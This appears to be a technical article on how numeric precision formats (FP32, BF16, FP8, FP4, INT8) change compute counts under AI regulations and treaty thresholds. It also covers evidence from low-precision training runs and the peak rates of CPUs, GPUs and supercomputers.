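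The Commission does not name the numeric format in its worked examples. In one, a language model used 370,000 hours of H100 time, and the calculation assumes 50 percent utilization and a speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, the H100's 16-bit peak. This gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer had trained the model in FP8 for the same number of hours at the same utilization, it would have performed twice as many operations, and 1.3 × 10^24 would be the correct total under equal counting.

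Erben and colleagues state the missing condition that H must be the peak for the format the developer used. When the same chips run several formats and the work in each can't be separated, they recommend using the peak of the shortest format as a cautious choice, but this can be too cautious. If H100s spend 90 percent of their time on FP16 and 10 percent on FP8, using the FP8 peak throughout overstates the total by about 80 percent, assuming the same utilization in both. The European Commission allows an error of 30 percent of the reported figure, so using the wrong format's peak can easily use up the whole allowance.

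Limits on the speed of a cluster have the same weakness. Biden's order also covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for AI training. It takes about 101,000 H100s to reach that speed in 16-bit formats and 51,000 in FP8. It takes 44,000 B300s in 16-bit formats but only 7,400 in FP4. A company could move from well below the limit to well above it by buying new chips that are only slightly better for its 16-bit work.

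Treaty proposals use such speed limits as well. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include numerical thresholds, and three of those limit hardware speed as well as the size of training runs. One sets its speed limit at 16 H100s, and the other two give theirs in FLOP/s. Aguirre's proposal would regulate systems above 10^18 FLOP/s and prohibit those above 10^20, and Miotti's sets both limits ten times lower. The comparison gives no number format for the FLOP/s limits. About 50 H100s would reach Miotti's lower limit of 10^17 FLOP/s in FP8, but it would take about 100 in 16-bit formats or 1,500 in FP32.

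### Definitions with a fixed format

A lawmaker can avoid the ambiguity by naming a format. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) defines floating-point operations as single-precision (32-bit) operations. But developers do most training arithmetic in shorter formats. Read literally, the definition would leave out nearly all the matrix multiplications in a 16-bit training run, so a developer could train a model of almost any size without reaching the limit. The definition includes no conversion for shorter operations. Negotiators could add one, counting two 16-bit or four 8-bit operations as one 32-bit operation. That would close most of the gap but bring back the incentive to use shorter numbers.

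*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. This draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, counts FLOP either as the equivalent number of FP16 operations or as the total in the format used, whichever is higher. If "equivalent" means equivalent by bit length, which the draft does not specify, one FP32 operation counts as two. One FP8 operation still counts as one, because its FP16 equivalent is only half an operation.

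The combined rule therefore weights operations longer than 16 bits and counts the rest alike. For current training it gives the same totals as the European rule. It closes the loophole of the 32-bit definition, and developers cannot lower their count by using numbers shorter than FP16. A developer who used FP32 would reach the threshold with half as many operations, but would have little reason to use it.

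The draft measures hardware in H100 equivalents, based on FP16 speed or TPP, and bars groups of more than 16 outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues intend the two kinds of limit to work together, with the cap on unmonitored hardware making it impractically slow to train a prohibited model in secret.

### Sixteen H100s

The draft treaty requires monitoring of any training run above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits runs above 10^24. The notes to an online version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, give the time 16 H100s would need to reach each threshold, assuming FP8 arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. At half their peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s each, the 16 chips perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so they reach 10^22 in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

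With 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips perform 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second and take twice as long to reach each threshold, 14.6 days for the lower and four years for the upper. The notes describe their assumptions as realistic but optimistic, and utilization is a separate uncertainty. If FP8 training reached only 35 percent of peak, for example, the lower threshold would take 10.4 days.

| How to count toward a threshold of 10^22 | Training in FP8 | Training in 16-bit |
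|---|---|---|
| Every operation once | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| FP16 equivalent or total, whichever is higher | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| Weighted by bits, threshold in 16-bit operations | 14.6 days | 14.6 days |
| Weighted by bits, threshold in 32-bit operations | 29 days | 29 days |

Under bit weighting, the chips reach the threshold in 14.6 days whichever training format they use. At half of peak they process 1.27 × 10^17 bit-operations per second, and the threshold of 10^22 16-bit operations equals 1.6 × 10^23 bit-operations. An inspector who knows the number of chips, the time and the utilization can calculate the total without knowing what the program did. But in those 14.6 days the FP8 run performs 2 × 10^22 operations, enough to train the same model on twice as much data, so the FP8 model would probably be better even though both runs have the same weighted total.

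Counting every operation once correctly separates the two runs, at 2 × 10^22 operations for one and 10^22 for the other. But the inspector then has to know the format, which can't be worked out from the number of chips and the electricity bill. For a hidden run, the inspector can only assume a format, and the safe assumption is the shortest one the chips can train in.

The two rules also work poorly together when one treaty uses both. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,184. Under a cap at that level, a cluster can perform 15.8 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, 31.6 in 8-bit and 63.3 in 4-bit. At 50 percent utilization, it would take at least four years, two years or one year, respectively, to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. Chip makers could therefore halve the time by introducing a usable training format with half as many bits, even if every owner stayed within the hardware cap. MIRI's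 *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* relies on the two-year figure, describing 730 days as unprecedentedly long for a training run and probably long enough to attract attention, so one year would be a weaker safeguard. MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP are still ambiguous in places.

The cost of a run depends on the format in the same way. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at about a million dollars. This figure is based on estimates for B200s running in FP8 at 50 percent utilization, which would take about 123,000 chip-hours. In 16-bit formats, the same number of operations would take 247,000 chip-hours and cost about two million dollars.

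Bit weighting is therefore the better rule for limiting chips, because nobody knows how they will be used, and equal counting is the better rule for training runs, because it follows the work that goes into the model. Under either rule, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a definite number of chip-hours only for a given numeric format, so expressing a world total in training runs requires choosing the format those runs would use.

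## Which number formats frontier training uses

Comparing a world total in 8-bit operations with a frontier training run is fair only if developers train in 8-bit formats and an 8-bit operation contributes about as much to the finished model as a 16-bit one. Most of the public evidence on both points comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and NVIDIA, which sells AI chips.

### Mixed-precision training

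Developers who say they train in FP8 or FP4 use that format for only part of the work. They use mixed-precision training, with lower-precision formats for the steps that take the most arithmetic and higher-precision formats where small errors would build up.

Most of the arithmetic is in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Each linear layer needs three such multiplications per training step. The forward pass uses one to compute the layer's output, and the backward pass uses two to compute gradients, which measure how the model's error changes with the layer's inputs and with its weights. Each multiplication takes two operations per parameter per token, so the three add up to the usual six FLOP per parameter per token. A low-precision recipe rounds the numbers being multiplied to FP8 or FP4, and the matrix unit adds up the products in a format with more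 bits.

The weights need more precision because each training step changes them very little. Suppose a weight is 1 and each step should add 0.001. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so if the weight is stored in BF16, every update is rounded away. After a thousand steps the weight is still 1, whereas in FP32 it reaches 2. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, update that copy, and round it again for each multiplication. They also use longer formats for gradient sums and optimizer states, the running averages that determine the size of each update.

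| Part of training | DeepSeek-V3 | NVIDIA's FP4 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to most linear-layer multiplications | FP8 | FP4 |
| Master weights | FP32 | FP32 |
| Weight gradients | FP32 | FP32 |
| Optimizer states | BF16 | FP32 |

The DeepSeek column follows the survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), and the other follows NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). NVIDIA's recipe also keeps the attention calculation, normalization and embeddings in BF16 or FP32.

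When training a model with 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA reduced the precision of the gradient sums for the output layer from FP32 to BF16 to save communication time. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company's report on the model, training became unstable after about 8 trillion tokens because part of the gradient was too small to represent with BF16's seven fraction bits. Training recovered after the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32.

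### Scaling factors

Short formats also cover a narrow range. The largest FP4 number is 6 and the smallest above zero is 0.5, while the numbers in a neural network can differ in size by factors of thousands. The program therefore divides each group of numbers by a scaling factor so that the largest just fits, then multiplies the result by the same factor.

A single unusually large number, or outlier, can make the rest of its group much less precise. If one number is 600 and the rest are around 10, the scaling factor is 100. The 600 becomes 6, but each 10 becomes 0.1, which rounds to zero. Smaller groups limit the damage. DeepSeek-V3 uses groups of 128 for activations (the numbers passed between layers) and blocks of 128 by 128 for weights. MXFP4, an industry-standard 4-bit format, has one factor for every 32 numbers, and NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one for every 16. NVFP4 can also fit each group more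 closely because it stores its factors in FP8, while MXFP4's factors must be powers of two.

Stable 4-bit training needs more than this. NVIDIA's recipe uses a reversible transformation to spread outliers over their neighbours before rounding some of the numbers. It also rounds gradients randomly, so that 0.1 becomes 0.5 one time in five and zero otherwise. This keeps the average at 0.1, whereas ordinary rounding would always give zero.

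### Adoption of 8-bit training

For *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI used a language model to search the technical reports and code of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 for their training formats. The search identified the format for 272 models, about a third. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models by around the third year and became the default within five years. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it will be the standard by around 2028.

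Epoch AI's chip-sales database counts in 8-bit operations, partly because Epoch understands that the major labs already train in 8-bit formats. This is compatible with the adoption study, which gives a small academic model the same weight as a frontier one and found that models that adopted a new format early were often in the top tenth by computing power. A few large developers could do most of the world's training in FP8 while most models still use BF16. The study also could not determine the format of many recent high-profile models, because their developers publish few details.

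Engineers disagree about which formats are standard. In September 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described FP8 training as "now widely adopted". Six months later, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on software for training large models, described BF16 as standard practice and both FP8 and FP4 as more aggressive. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) calls low precision a standard technique. It also mentions a rumour that OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-120B in FP4, but reports finding no public documentation of the training.

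FP8 has spread beyond the largest companies. *Puro-2B* (2026), a small model, was trained with FP8 from the first step, on RTX 5090 gaming cards, for less than $5,090.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the case for FP8

The first large public example was DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

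NVIDIA's software had supported FP8 training for some time, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) states that no earlier open-source large model had used it. DeepSeek first compared FP8 with BF16 on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters and found a relative accuracy loss of less than 0.25 percent. It did not repeat the comparison on the full-sized model, which would have required training that model twice.

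DeepSeek used the more accurate FP8 variant, with three fraction bits, for both the forward and backward passes, whereas earlier recipes had used the wide-range variant for gradients. Its engineers also wrote their own matrix-multiplication code, because the tensor cores in Hopper GPUs keep only about 14 bits in their running sums when they multiply FP8 numbers. The code moves the partial sums to FP32 after every four tensor-core instructions. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues from this that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had no reason to write its own code. That is a fair point about FP8 before 2025, and it also suggests that hardware can have a high FP8 peak for some years before developers can train with it, as H100s had been on sale for about two years by then.

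DeepSeek appears to have kept FP8 for its next generation, V4. The model card lists the base models as "FP8 Mixed" and the finished models as a mixture of FP4 and FP8. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that FP4 was introduced only after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In the later phase, the program rounded some of the weights to FP4 so that the model would adapt to the lower precision, then converted them to FP8 for the multiplications, so the training arithmetic was still 8-bit. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

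### Pretraining in FP4

NVIDIA's first long FP4 experiment compared two copies of a 12-billion-parameter model, each trained on 10 trillion tokens, one in NVFP4 and one in FP8. The FP4 copy's loss, a measure of error in predicting text, was less than 1 percent higher than the FP8 copy's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. The two copies scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58 percent for FP4 and 62.62 percent for FP8). The FP4 copy scored three points lower on coding but three points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

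NVIDIA's earlier experiment with NVFP4 tested accuracy but not speed. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) notes that it simulated the format by rounding numbers to 4 bits and then multiplying them in BF16. The Nemotron 3 models that followed used real FP4 arithmetic. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA tried switching the middle-sized model from FP4 to 8-bit numbers after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the test scores did not, so NVIDIA trained the final model in NVFP4 throughout.

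Nemotron 3 Ultra is the largest public case of training in FP4. It has 55 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. At three points in the run, NVIDIA copied the model, continued training the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared it with the original. The average gap was below 0.4 percent. A model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have done better than these copies, so the true penalty from FP4 could be larger. Training became unstable for a second time at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause and shortened the planned run. Switching to BF16 did not help, so FP4 rounding at that stage was probably not the cause.

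Several other groups reported 4-bit results in the second half of 2026. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of earlier recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model with simulated 4-bit arithmetic. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends FP4 to the optimizer and the attention calculation, which other recipes leave in formats with more bits, but tests this on only 64 billion tokens.

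| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% |
| Nemotron-H 8B (Agrusa and colleagues) | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Agrusa and colleagues) | 3 billion | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | under 0.84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (Wang and colleagues) | part of 20 billion | 2 billion | 0.2% |

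The short runs are weak evidence because Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. When they used FP4 in every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training went normally for 300 billion tokens and then failed. Keeping the last 15 percent of the layers in BF16 prevented the failure. NVIDIA's own recipe makes nearly the same exception, so "FP4" runs using either recipe include a good deal of 16-bit arithmetic.

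Publicly documented training runs are also smaller than frontier runs. NVIDIA puts a frontier training run at tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP, which is 10^25 operations or more. DeepSeek-V4, trained in FP8, used slightly less compute than the bottom of that range, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, trained in FP4, used two-thirds as much as DeepSeek-V4. It would be surprising if FP8 stopped working at ten times the size, because the gap was small in the largest comparisons. FP4 is less certain to work at that size, because some of its problems appear only late in training.

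### Learning per operation

Counting every operation equally assumes that a run in short numbers learns as much as a run of the same size in long ones. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tested this by training 465 small language models in formats of 3 to 16 bits. They describe the loss L with a standard formula for language models, but replace the number of parameters N with a smaller effective number:

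L = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because rounding separately reduces the model's effective size in three places: the weights, the activations and the attention calculation. The full version has a different γ for each.

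For a fixed number of operations, the best loss a developer can reach depends on N_eff × D, so each operation effectively counts as only N_eff/N of one. The next table shows this ratio, calculated from the constants in the paper's appendix, including an offset in each exponent that the printed formula leaves out. The table assumes that halving the number of bits exactly doubles the chip's speed.

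| Bits | N_eff ÷ N | Speed relative to 16-bit | Useful speed relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.77 |

By this calculation, an 8-bit operation is worth about five-sixths of a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation is worth too little for its extra speed to make up the difference. Kumar and colleagues assume that cost is proportional to bit width, as in the American export rules, and conclude that 7 or 8 bits gives the best result for the money.

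"Scaling Laws for Precision" has held up better on 8-bit training than on 4-bit. Its formula was fitted to models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, using integer formats and rounding only in the forward pass. Each matrix of activations had a single scaling factor, so one outlier could make thousands of other values less precise. Activations account for most of the 4-bit penalty in the fit, and NVFP4 and MXFP4 protect them by giving each small group of values its own scaling factor.

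Later studies have revised the 4-bit estimate. *QuEST* (2025) also uses an effective parameter count, but with a better rounding method, and puts the best precision at around 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that low-precision results differed significantly from the predictions of Kumar and colleagues. Its formula treats exponent bits, fraction bits and the size of the scaling groups separately. It also predicts that a low-precision model eventually stops benefiting from more data and gets worse, though larger models and smaller groups postpone that point. How much less a low-precision operation counts therefore depends on the training method, and the difference has been shrinking as methods improve.

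### The cost of a small loss gap

A gap of 0.4 percent in the loss matters because even large increases in computing power lower the loss by only a few percent. The gap should be judged by the extra training needed to close it. If doubling the operations lowers the loss by d percent, then closing a gap of g percent takes about 2^(g/d) times as many operations. Dividing a format's speed advantage by that factor gives its net advantage.

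The value of d depends on the model and the data, and it shrinks as a run gets larger because each doubling removes less of the remaining loss. The table uses 2 percent and 1 percent as examples.

| Format and loss gap | Speed relative to 16-bit | Remaining if d = 2% | Remaining if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 0.25% | 2 | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| FP4, 0.4% | 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| FP4, 1.2% | 4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

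FP8 keeps most of its advantage in either case. FP4's improvement over FP8 could be anywhere from large to zero, depending on how well the training recipe works.

Wang and colleagues directly measured how much extra training a 4-bit model needs to reach the same loss as a BF16 model. It needed 20 percent more steps without their correction for weights that flip back and forth between neighbouring FP4 values, and 5 percent more with the correction. They checked the loss only every 768 steps, and 5 percent is one interval between checks, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to almost 10 percent.

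NVIDIA argues that the gap doesn't matter much because test scores stay about the same. Similar scores are reassuring for anyone who wants to use the model, but they are weak evidence that nothing was lost. Individual scores in the 12-billion-parameter comparison moved by three points in both directions, and tests that noisy might not show the benefit of a good deal of extra training either.

So far, the larger loss has come from low-precision formats speeding up training by less than their peak rates imply. NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion parameters on B200 GPUs and found that FP8 was 1.33 times as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 was 1.59 times as fast, although the chip's matrix units are two and four times as fast in those formats. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speedup of only about 20 percent from NVFP4 and a switch to BF16 for the last quarter of training.

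The parts of training that stay in longer formats explain some of the shortfall. In *Puro-2B*, FP8 covered 72 percent of the computation. If that part had taken 72 percent of the time and then ran twice as fast, the whole program would run 1 ÷ (0.28 + 0.36), or 1.56, times as fast. The measured speedup was 1.36 times, or 1.34 after adjusting for the slightly worse model, so the 16-bit work and other delays account for nearly all of the shortfall from the expected doubling. Larger models spend more of their time in big matrix multiplications and may gain more, but an 8-bit peak still overstates how much faster developers can train.

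### Training in INT8

Epoch AI's H100 equivalent accepts either FP8 or INT8 as the 8-bit format, but FP8 is more useful for training. INT8 values are evenly spaced, so the largest is only 127 times the smallest positive value. In the more accurate variant of FP8, the largest is about 230,000 times the smallest. Gradients vary widely in size, so INT8 either cuts off the large ones or turns the small ones into zero.

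This makes INT8 training difficult but not impossible. Agrusa and colleagues credit two INT8 methods, SwitchBack and JetFire, with helping to make 8-bit training practical for the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Kumar and colleagues also trained integer models successfully at 8 bits, but this offers only some support because they kept the backward pass, which computes the gradients, in high precision. Neither DeepSeek nor NVIDIA describes pretraining a large model in INT8.

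INT8 works much better for inference than for training because the weights no longer change, there are no gradients, and engineers can choose the scaling factors in advance and check the results. An INT8 total can therefore include operations that are available for running models but that nobody uses to train them.

NVIDIA's A100 has INT8 units but no FP8 units. Epoch AI counts it as 0.32 of an H100, based on its INT8 speed. But a developer would normally train on it in BF16, which runs at half that speed, or 0.16 of an H100 running FP8. Counted by BF16 speed, the million or so A100s and A800s in Epoch AI's estimates for 2022 and 2023 would equal 160,000 H100s instead of 320,000. The difference is about 1 percent of the world total in January 2026.

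For a single machine or an older stock of chips, the error can be much larger. LineShine's INT8 peak is 3.6 times its FP16 peak, and both groups that trained models on it used BF16 or FP32.

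## What CPUs, older GPUs and supercomputers gain from lower precision

Halving the number of bits doubles the speed for some number formats on some chips. Other chips gain nothing from a shorter format, and some become thirty times faster. Analysts often assume a doubling when they convert a processor's speed from one format to another. For eight processors, the table lists the highest dense peak in each format, in trillions of operations per second.

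| Processor | Year | FP64 | FP32 | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 8180 (AVX-512) | 2017 | 2.06 | 4.12 | none | 5.5 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P (AMX) | 2024 | 13.1 | 26.2 | 419 | 839 |
| NVIDIA P100 | 2016 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 21.2 | none |
| NVIDIA V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 125 | 63 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 67 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 2022 | 1.3 | 83 | 165 | 661 |
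| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 |

"None" means the chip has no fast arithmetic in that format, so a program has to calculate in a longer one. No chip among the eight doubles its speed at every step down in precision.

### CPUs with vector units only

AVX-512 is a set of vector instructions, found on many server CPUs, that work on 512-bit registers. Each register holds eight FP64 numbers, sixteen FP32 numbers or sixty-four INT8 numbers. Most Intel server cores with AVX-512 have two such vector units, so a core completes 32 FP32 multiply-adds per cycle. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, which makes 64 operations per cycle. On Intel's user forum, oleotiger1 asked why Intel's documents gave 64 rather than 32, having counted each multiply-add as one operation.

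*SMASH*, a thesis on sparse matrices (Shivdikar, 2021), gives the Xeon 8180 a peak of 4.12 teraFLOP/s in FP32 and 2.06 in FP64. These figures fit the chip's actual 28 cores running at 2.3 GHz, although the thesis lists 24 cores.

The 8180 has no 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. It can store numbers in FP16 and convert them to FP32 before calculating. This halves the memory they take up, so a program that mostly waits for memory may run faster, but the chip's peak throughput stays the same.

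The 8180 can do only about a third more operations per cycle in INT8 than in FP32. According to Intel's tuning guide for AI, CPUs of this kind need three instructions to multiply INT8 numbers and add up the products. That works out to about 85 operations per core per cycle. Later chips have an instruction called VNNI that does all three steps at once, and they reach 256 operations per core per cycle, the full four times the FP32 rate.

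Newer CPUs don't always support more formats. Intel's guide lists BF16 vector instructions for the Cooper Lake generation but not for Ice Lake, which came out a year later. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel's 2026 Clearwater Forest chips have up to 288 cores but no AVX-512. An analyst therefore needs to know which CPU models a data center has, not just when the owner bought them.

### CPUs with matrix units

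In 2023 Intel added a matrix unit to each core of its main server CPUs, with new instructions called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Intel's *借助英特尔® 高级矩阵扩展（英特尔® AMX）加速人工智能 (AI) 工作负载* (2023) gives their speed as 1,024 operations per cycle in BF16 and 2,048 in INT8. Going from FP32 to BF16 on such a core raises the peak sixteenfold, with a factor of two from the shorter numbers and a factor of eight from the matrix unit.

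The Xeon 6980P, one of Intel's largest CPUs with AMX, has 128 cores. Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists a base clock of 2.0 GHz, a boost clock of 3.2 GHz with all cores active, and a maximum of 3.9 GHz. At 3.2 GHz, the peaks are:

FP32 with AVX-512: 64 × 128 × 3.2 × 10^9 = 26.2 teraFLOP/s

BF16 with AMX: 1,024 × 128 × 3.2 × 10^9 = 419 teraFLOP/s

The CPU's BF16 peak is a third higher than an A100's. Doubling the CPU's FP32 speed to estimate it would give 52 teraFLOP/s, an eighth of that peak.

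| Clock speed | FP32, teraFLOP/s | BF16, teraFLOP/s | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 GHz (base) | 16.4 | 262 | 4,194 |
| 3.2 GHz (all-core boost) | 26.2 | 419 | 6,711 |
| 3.9 GHz (maximum) | 31.9 | 511 | 8,179 |

The maximum clock speed is a poor choice for calculating peak throughput because a CPU normally reaches it with only a few cores active. The all-core boost can also be too high, since vector and matrix instructions use more power and many CPUs slow down to run them. The 2.3 GHz in Shivdikar's figures is the 8180's all-core limit for AVX-512, which is below the chip's ordinary base clock of 2.5 GHz. For a total covering many CPUs, the best choice is the all-core clock for the instructions used. Where the manufacturer doesn't publish one, the base clock is a reasonable substitute.

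### CPUs under the American chip controls

The choice of clock speed can also have legal consequences. American export rules set a threshold of 4,800 for TPP, which is peak speed multiplied by bit length. The 6980P is below 4,800 at its base clock and well above it at its all-core boost clock.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that regulators have not said which clock speed to use for CPUs, but the rule calls for the maximum value theoretically possible, which favors a boost clock. CSET uses the all-core boost clock where the manufacturer advertises one and the base clock otherwise.

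CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs with hardware for AI. It found that three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy CPU and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full license for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-center CPUs appeared to qualify for an expedited license. CSET thinks regulators probably did not intend to control CPUs, which they left out of the main rule's list of chip types.

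CSET checked each product's TPP and its performance relative to chip area, and whether the company designed or marketed it for data centers. It could not find the area of every chip. If a company published a figure in trillions of operations per second, CSET multiplied that by the bit length. For most CPUs, it had to calculate the speed from operations per core per cycle, the number of cores and the clock speed, as in the example above. The method assumes good cooling and no waiting for memory, so the results are upper bounds. CSET considers this consistent with the rule, which also uses theoretical maximums.

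On a CPU with AVX-512 and VNNI, the choice of format doesn't affect TPP. Each core has a TPP of 2,048 per cycle whether it does 32 operations in FP64, 64 in FP32 or 256 in INT8. AMX raises that to 16,384. If Intel disabled AMX on the 6980P, the chip's TPP would drop from 6,711 to 839. CSET expects American companies to respond to the controls in this way, and notes that Intel has already disabled a vector extension on one family of CPUs for other reasons.

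### GPUs before and after tensor cores

NVIDIA's GPUs followed the doubling rule only briefly. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that FP16 hardware arrived with the Pascal generation in 2016 and that earlier GPUs could only emulate FP16 in software. The Pascal-generation P100 runs FP16 on its vector units at exactly twice its FP32 speed and four times its FP64 speed.

The V100 added tensor cores a year later, which raised its FP16 peak to eight times its FP32 peak. Those tensor cores can't handle INT8, which runs on the vector units at four times the FP32 speed, so the V100 is half as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. Assuming that 8-bit speed is double the 16-bit speed would put its 8-bit peak at 250 teraOP/s, four times the actual figure.

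The next generation, Turing, added INT8 to the tensor cores in 2018, which restored the doubling from 16 to 8 bits. The A100 added FP64 to the tensor cores in 2020, so the A100 and H100 have the same peak in FP64 on their tensor cores as in FP32 on their vector units. CAICT probably doubled the FP64 speed of supercomputers to convert it to FP32. This would be right for most CPUs, but doubling the H100's FP64 tensor-core peak gives 134 teraFLOP/s, when its FP32 peak is 67.

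Gaming cards have different ratios. NVIDIA gives the RTX 4090 very little FP64 hardware, so the card is 64 times faster in FP32 than in FP64. Its 16-bit peak is only twice its FP32 peak, because the tensor cores on these cards run at half speed when they add FP16 products in FP32, as training usually requires. When they add the products in FP16 instead, the RTX 4090's peak is 330 teraFLOP/s.

Going from 16 to 8 bits multiplies Rubin's peak by 4.4 instead of doubling it. NVIDIA published the FP8 peak of 17,500 teraFLOP/s in June 2026 and marks its Rubin specifications as preliminary. Early versions of *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, by Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, used about 4,000 teraFLOP/s. Matsuoka later traced that number to outside lists that had put the 16-bit speed in the FP8 column.

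Even at 8 bits, the speed of the newest chips can depend on the number format. The B200 runs INT8 and FP8 equally fast, but NVIDIA removed most of the INT8 hardware from the B300. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, by researchers at AMD, gives the B300's INT8 peak as 330 teraOP/s. The chip's dense FP8 peak is about 5,000 teraFLOP/s, at least fifteen times higher.

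### Gains on whole supercomputers

The ratio of a supercomputer's HPL-MxP score to its ordinary HPL score shows roughly how much the whole machine gains from shorter formats. According to TOP500 (2026), the ratio is 9.2 for El Capitan, 11.5 for Aurora and 8.4 for Frontier. It is only 3.6 for LineShine, but 24.4 for SoftBank's CHIE-4.

The chips' peak rates predict these gains only loosely. The 16-bit peak of Frontier's MI250X GPUs is four times their FP64 matrix peak, but the machine's actual gain was more than twice that. HPL on Frontier reaches about 36 teraFLOP/s per GPU, far below the matrix peak of 95.7 and closer to the vector peak of 48. The 16-bit peak is eight times the vector peak, which is close to the actual gain. For CHIE-4, the peaks overestimate the gain. The 16-bit peak of its B200s is 61 times their FP64 peak, but the machine achieved less than half that gain.

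### Building FP64 results from short multiplications

Low-precision hardware can also produce high-precision results. The Ozaki scheme splits long numbers into pieces that fit a low-precision matrix unit. Similarly, a person who can only multiply two-digit numbers can still multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on paper, by multiplying both 12 and 34 by each of 56 and 78, shifting the four products into place and adding them.

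An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, and an INT8 number holds seven bits and a sign. According to the AMD study, splitting each FP64 number into seven or eight INT8 slices is therefore enough for FP64 accuracy. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other takes 49 to 64 matrix multiplications. Programs can skip the products of the least significant slices, which are too small to affect the result, leaving about 28 to 36 multiplications.

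A newer version, Ozaki II, needs fewer multiplications because it works with remainders. For example, dividing 12 by 7, 11 and 13 leaves remainders of 5, 1 and 12, and dividing 17 by the same numbers leaves 3, 6 and 4. Multiplying the two remainders for each divisor, then dividing by that divisor again, leaves 1, 6 and 9. Only one number from 0 to 1,000 has those remainders, and it is 204, the product of 12 and 17. The range stops at 1,000 because 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001.

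Ozaki II scales the FP64 matrices to whole numbers and divides them by numbers up to 256 that share no common factors, so the remainders fit in INT8. It then does one matrix multiplication for each divisor and reconstructs the answer from the results. FP64 accuracy takes 15 or 16 divisors. Sixteen divisors can represent a number of about 125 bits, which is enough to add up thousands of the 106-bit products of two 53-bit numbers.

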